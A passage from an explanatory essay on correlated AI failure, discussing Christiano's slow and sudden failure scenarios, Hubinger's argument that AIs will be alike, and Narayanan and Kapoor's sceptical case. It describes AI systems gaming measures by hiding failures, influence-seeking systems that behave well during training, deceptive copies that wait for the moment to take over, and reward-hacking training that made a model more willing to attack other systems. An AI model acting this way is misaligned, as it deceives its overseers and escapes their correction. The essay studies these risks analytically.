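In the slow case, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force's systems might reduce reported crimes, which are easier to count than actual crimes. For a while, people notice the difference and improve the measure. But the systems start raising their scores in ways people can't follow, such as hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People then need AI to help correct the measures, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Many people get richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

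This is the case-handling model's problem on the scale of a whole society. It can arise even if the systems only optimize the scores their developers chose. The systems don't have to be copies of one model or fail in the same week, because developers everywhere may reward what is easy to measure.

The sudden case requires systems with aims of their own. Training tests a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. Its score would therefore not distinguish it from a system that only wanted to do the job. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Some would misbehave openly, like an automated company that ran off with its money. If people dealt well with these small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that persuaded them to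 do more.

Christiano argues that society would eventually reach a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He thinks this failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would push a few systems into conditions their training had not covered. Their failures would make the shock worse and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions, while frightened people also made mistakes. Influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave well, because they would have more to gain from what they controlled after the disaster than from keeping people's trust.

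A chain of failures like this could start without any system having aims of its own, but it would take systems with such aims to make the damage permanent. After an ordinary accident, people can switch off the broken systems and rebuild, but in this scenario the remaining systems are too sophisticated to remove.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano gave a median expectation that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

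One reader objected that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this is very unlikely because leaders have no good way to coordinate and the most powerful have the most to lose. Another reader replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without much coordination. The objection is persuasive for systems with separate aims, but less persuasive for copies with the same flaw, which would fail together because they met the same trigger, without a plan or anything to gain.

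### Whether advanced AIs would be alike

Coordination would be easier between nearly identical systems. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AIs will probably be alike in how well aligned they are, meaning how closely their aims match what people intended.

Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to buy or adapt that model than to train their own. A government that distrusts a foreign supplier might train its own, but it would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next, so flaws could pass from one to the next. By the time smaller and more reckless developers can match the first model, the leaders will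 be far ahead.

One reader supported this with an example from aviation. Nearly all military aircraft in the First World War were biplanes, and by the Second World War the rival air forces all flew similar metal monoplanes. Another reader pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two atomic bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work better.

If Hubinger is right, well-aligned and badly aligned AIs are unlikely to exist side by side, so people could not count on good AIs to restrain bad ones. Much would depend on whether the first advanced model was well aligned. If it was deceptive, its copies could all behave well until the best moment to stop, and people might get no warning.

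Critics in the discussion doubted that the models would be so alike. One expected developers to use similar methods but thought alignment also depends on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and that fine-tuning will differ from one use to another. Hubinger answered that once a model can do every task, fine-tuning mostly selects which one it does and leaves its aims unchanged.

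Later evidence partly supports each side. The habit of mentioning goblins passed from one OpenAI model to the next, as Hubinger would expect. But Anthropic made a model far more willing to attack other organisations' systems by training it on tasks that rewarded cheating, so further training can change much more than the choice of task. Models from the same year also behaved very differently in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, although some of the better-behaved ones often suspected they were being tested.

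The same critic argued that similarity does not make a failure sudden. For people to get no warning, AIs would have to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a successful takeover, and being alike would not cause such a jump. Otherwise, clumsy early attempts would give them away. Another participant replied that no jump is needed if AIs learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they are strong enough to win. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they have enough support, so the captain may get no warning even though support grew gradually.

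They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Assuming that the problem remained unsolved and that abilities grew smoothly, the critic put the chance of an AI doing something comparable to embezzlement at 90%, doing major damage at 60%, and trying and failing to take over the world at 20%. These are guesses, but Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project does seem to be a warning of the most likely kind.

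### Five premises

A flawed objective might also cause a lasting disaster without any deception. For many copies of one model to do this, five things would have to be true:

1. One model fills many critical roles.
2. Something triggers its flaw in many places within a short time.
3. Smaller failures did not expose the flaw first.
4. The fallback relies on the same model or has withered from lack of use.
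5. The damage grows faster than people can correct it.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. But they are probably related, because an institution that gives one model many critical roles is likely to keep fewer people who can do the work without it. If that raised the chance that the fallback has weakened from 50% to 90%, the combined chance would rise to nearly 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why treating the premises as independent could lead someone to underestimate the risk.

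There is fairly good evidence that a few models fill many roles. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, says that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, says three companies hold 80% of the market. It adds that each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, which limits the damage from any one flaw. Much less is known about how many of these roles are critical. A hospital can manage for a week without a model that drafts letters, but perhaps not without one that decides which patients to see first.

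Shared triggers, such as CrowdStrike's update, have caused failures in other technologies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents built on the same base model may fail together, but that evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited". They are discussing systems in which several agents interact. Copies of a chatbot that serve separate users have failed together, as GPT-4o's did. Reid and colleagues describe a reluctance to publish failures, which may also partly explain the lack of evidence.

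Flaws can easily escape testing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. To cause a disaster, a flaw would also have to escape notice during ordinary use. Heavy use tends to expose flaws that cause failures at random, so the argument depends on a flaw whose trigger is rare until it appears almost everywhere.

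Researchers have measured some decline in people's ability to work without AI, but nothing like a complete loss of skill. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% in the months after they began using AI. A clinic with a decline of that size could probably still cope if it had to switch the AI off. In an experiment with 2,784 people, they were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Checks by other AI models may be a less dependable fallback than people, since different models share many weaknesses, as do the methods that make them safe.

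The weakest premise, with the least evidence behind it, is that damage would happen faster than it could be corrected. Developers have withdrawn faulty updates within hours or days. Repairing the damage takes longer, and correlated failures can prolong it further. Suppose a hospital's model wrongly closes 200 files a day for 30 days before the developer withdraws it. If the hospital's clerks can recheck 100 files a day, they need 60 days to recheck all 6,000. If nine neighbouring hospitals each lend enough clerks to recheck another 100 a day, the work takes six days. If all ten hospitals have the same problem, none can spare any clerks, and each needs 60 days.

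The delay would harm some patients, and a few might die, which nobody could reverse. But the backlog would shrink every day. Society would be unable to recover only if the failure also destroyed people's ability to make repairs, for example by disabling the power and communications that the clerks depend on, or left behind systems that resist removal, as in Christiano's sudden case. The record of quick corrections is only partly reassuring, because it is short and comes from a period when people could still do most of the work themselves.

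### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems exploit badly chosen measures. They mention an agent trained on a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. In the real world, they expect agents like this to be more ineffective than dangerous. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owner would switch it off long before anyone gave it more important work, because organisations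 usually want to see a system do well at minor tasks before trusting it with major ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their prediction of slow adoption and the low priority they give to speculative risks. Figures on adoption can support either view. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of US workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024. But Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that user counts can be misleading. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

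Visible errors also help keep companies careful. When self-driving cars cause harm, people can usually tell which company is responsible. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this pressure worked less well on social media companies, because researchers still disagree about how much harm their recommendation algorithms cause. A wrongly closed hospital file is more like the social media case, since the patient may never learn that a model closed it.

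If a serious failure does get through, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they cite internet worms that did billions of dollars of damage and a time when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Software makers and security researchers responded with automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, and nobody had to restrict internet access.

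Sceptics can also argue that varied uses make a general breakdown less likely. Hospitals, banks and power companies may use the same model, but a faulty form that causes a failure in a hospital would not reach the banks. The developer's updates are the triggers most likely to affect every customer at once, and they are also the easiest to reverse. The main exceptions are wars and large cyberattacks, the conditions in which Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure.

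### Flaws that pass the early tests

Sceptics assume that a system's behaviour on minor tasks shows how it will behave on major ones, which is the weakest part of their case. The paperclip robot would misbehave on its first task, but the case-handling model makes no mistakes as long as every file is complete, so hospitals keep giving it more responsibility. By the time the new form leaves files incomplete, the model has already passed the tests meant to keep flawed models away from important work.

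Narayanan and Kapoor describe a real flaw that testing missed. The records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, where it was supposed to warn of sepsis before then, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

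This example partly supports both sides. Hospitals adopted a tool with a flaw that the company hadn't found in testing, but the tool failed in everyday use, where people could discover the problem. If only rare conditions had triggered the flaw, people might not have noticed it before it did harm everywhere.

Sceptics have to rely on recovering from a flaw of that kind. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor concede that applications built on one model share its vulnerabilities, and that a careless company could be so large that its failure might "take down civilization with it". They see such concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents and recommend more competition and decentralisation. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, whereas Christiano imagines military leaders finding that automated forces ignore an order.

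In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor describe governments' efforts to build resilience as "underwhelming". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a useful measure recommended by OWASP, a software security organisation: setting limits in advance on how much damage one faulty agent can do. But it concludes that no single party can deal with compounding failures across many agents. For example, a hospital can keep enough clerks to handle its own files by hand, but it can't make the neighbours it would ask for help do the same.
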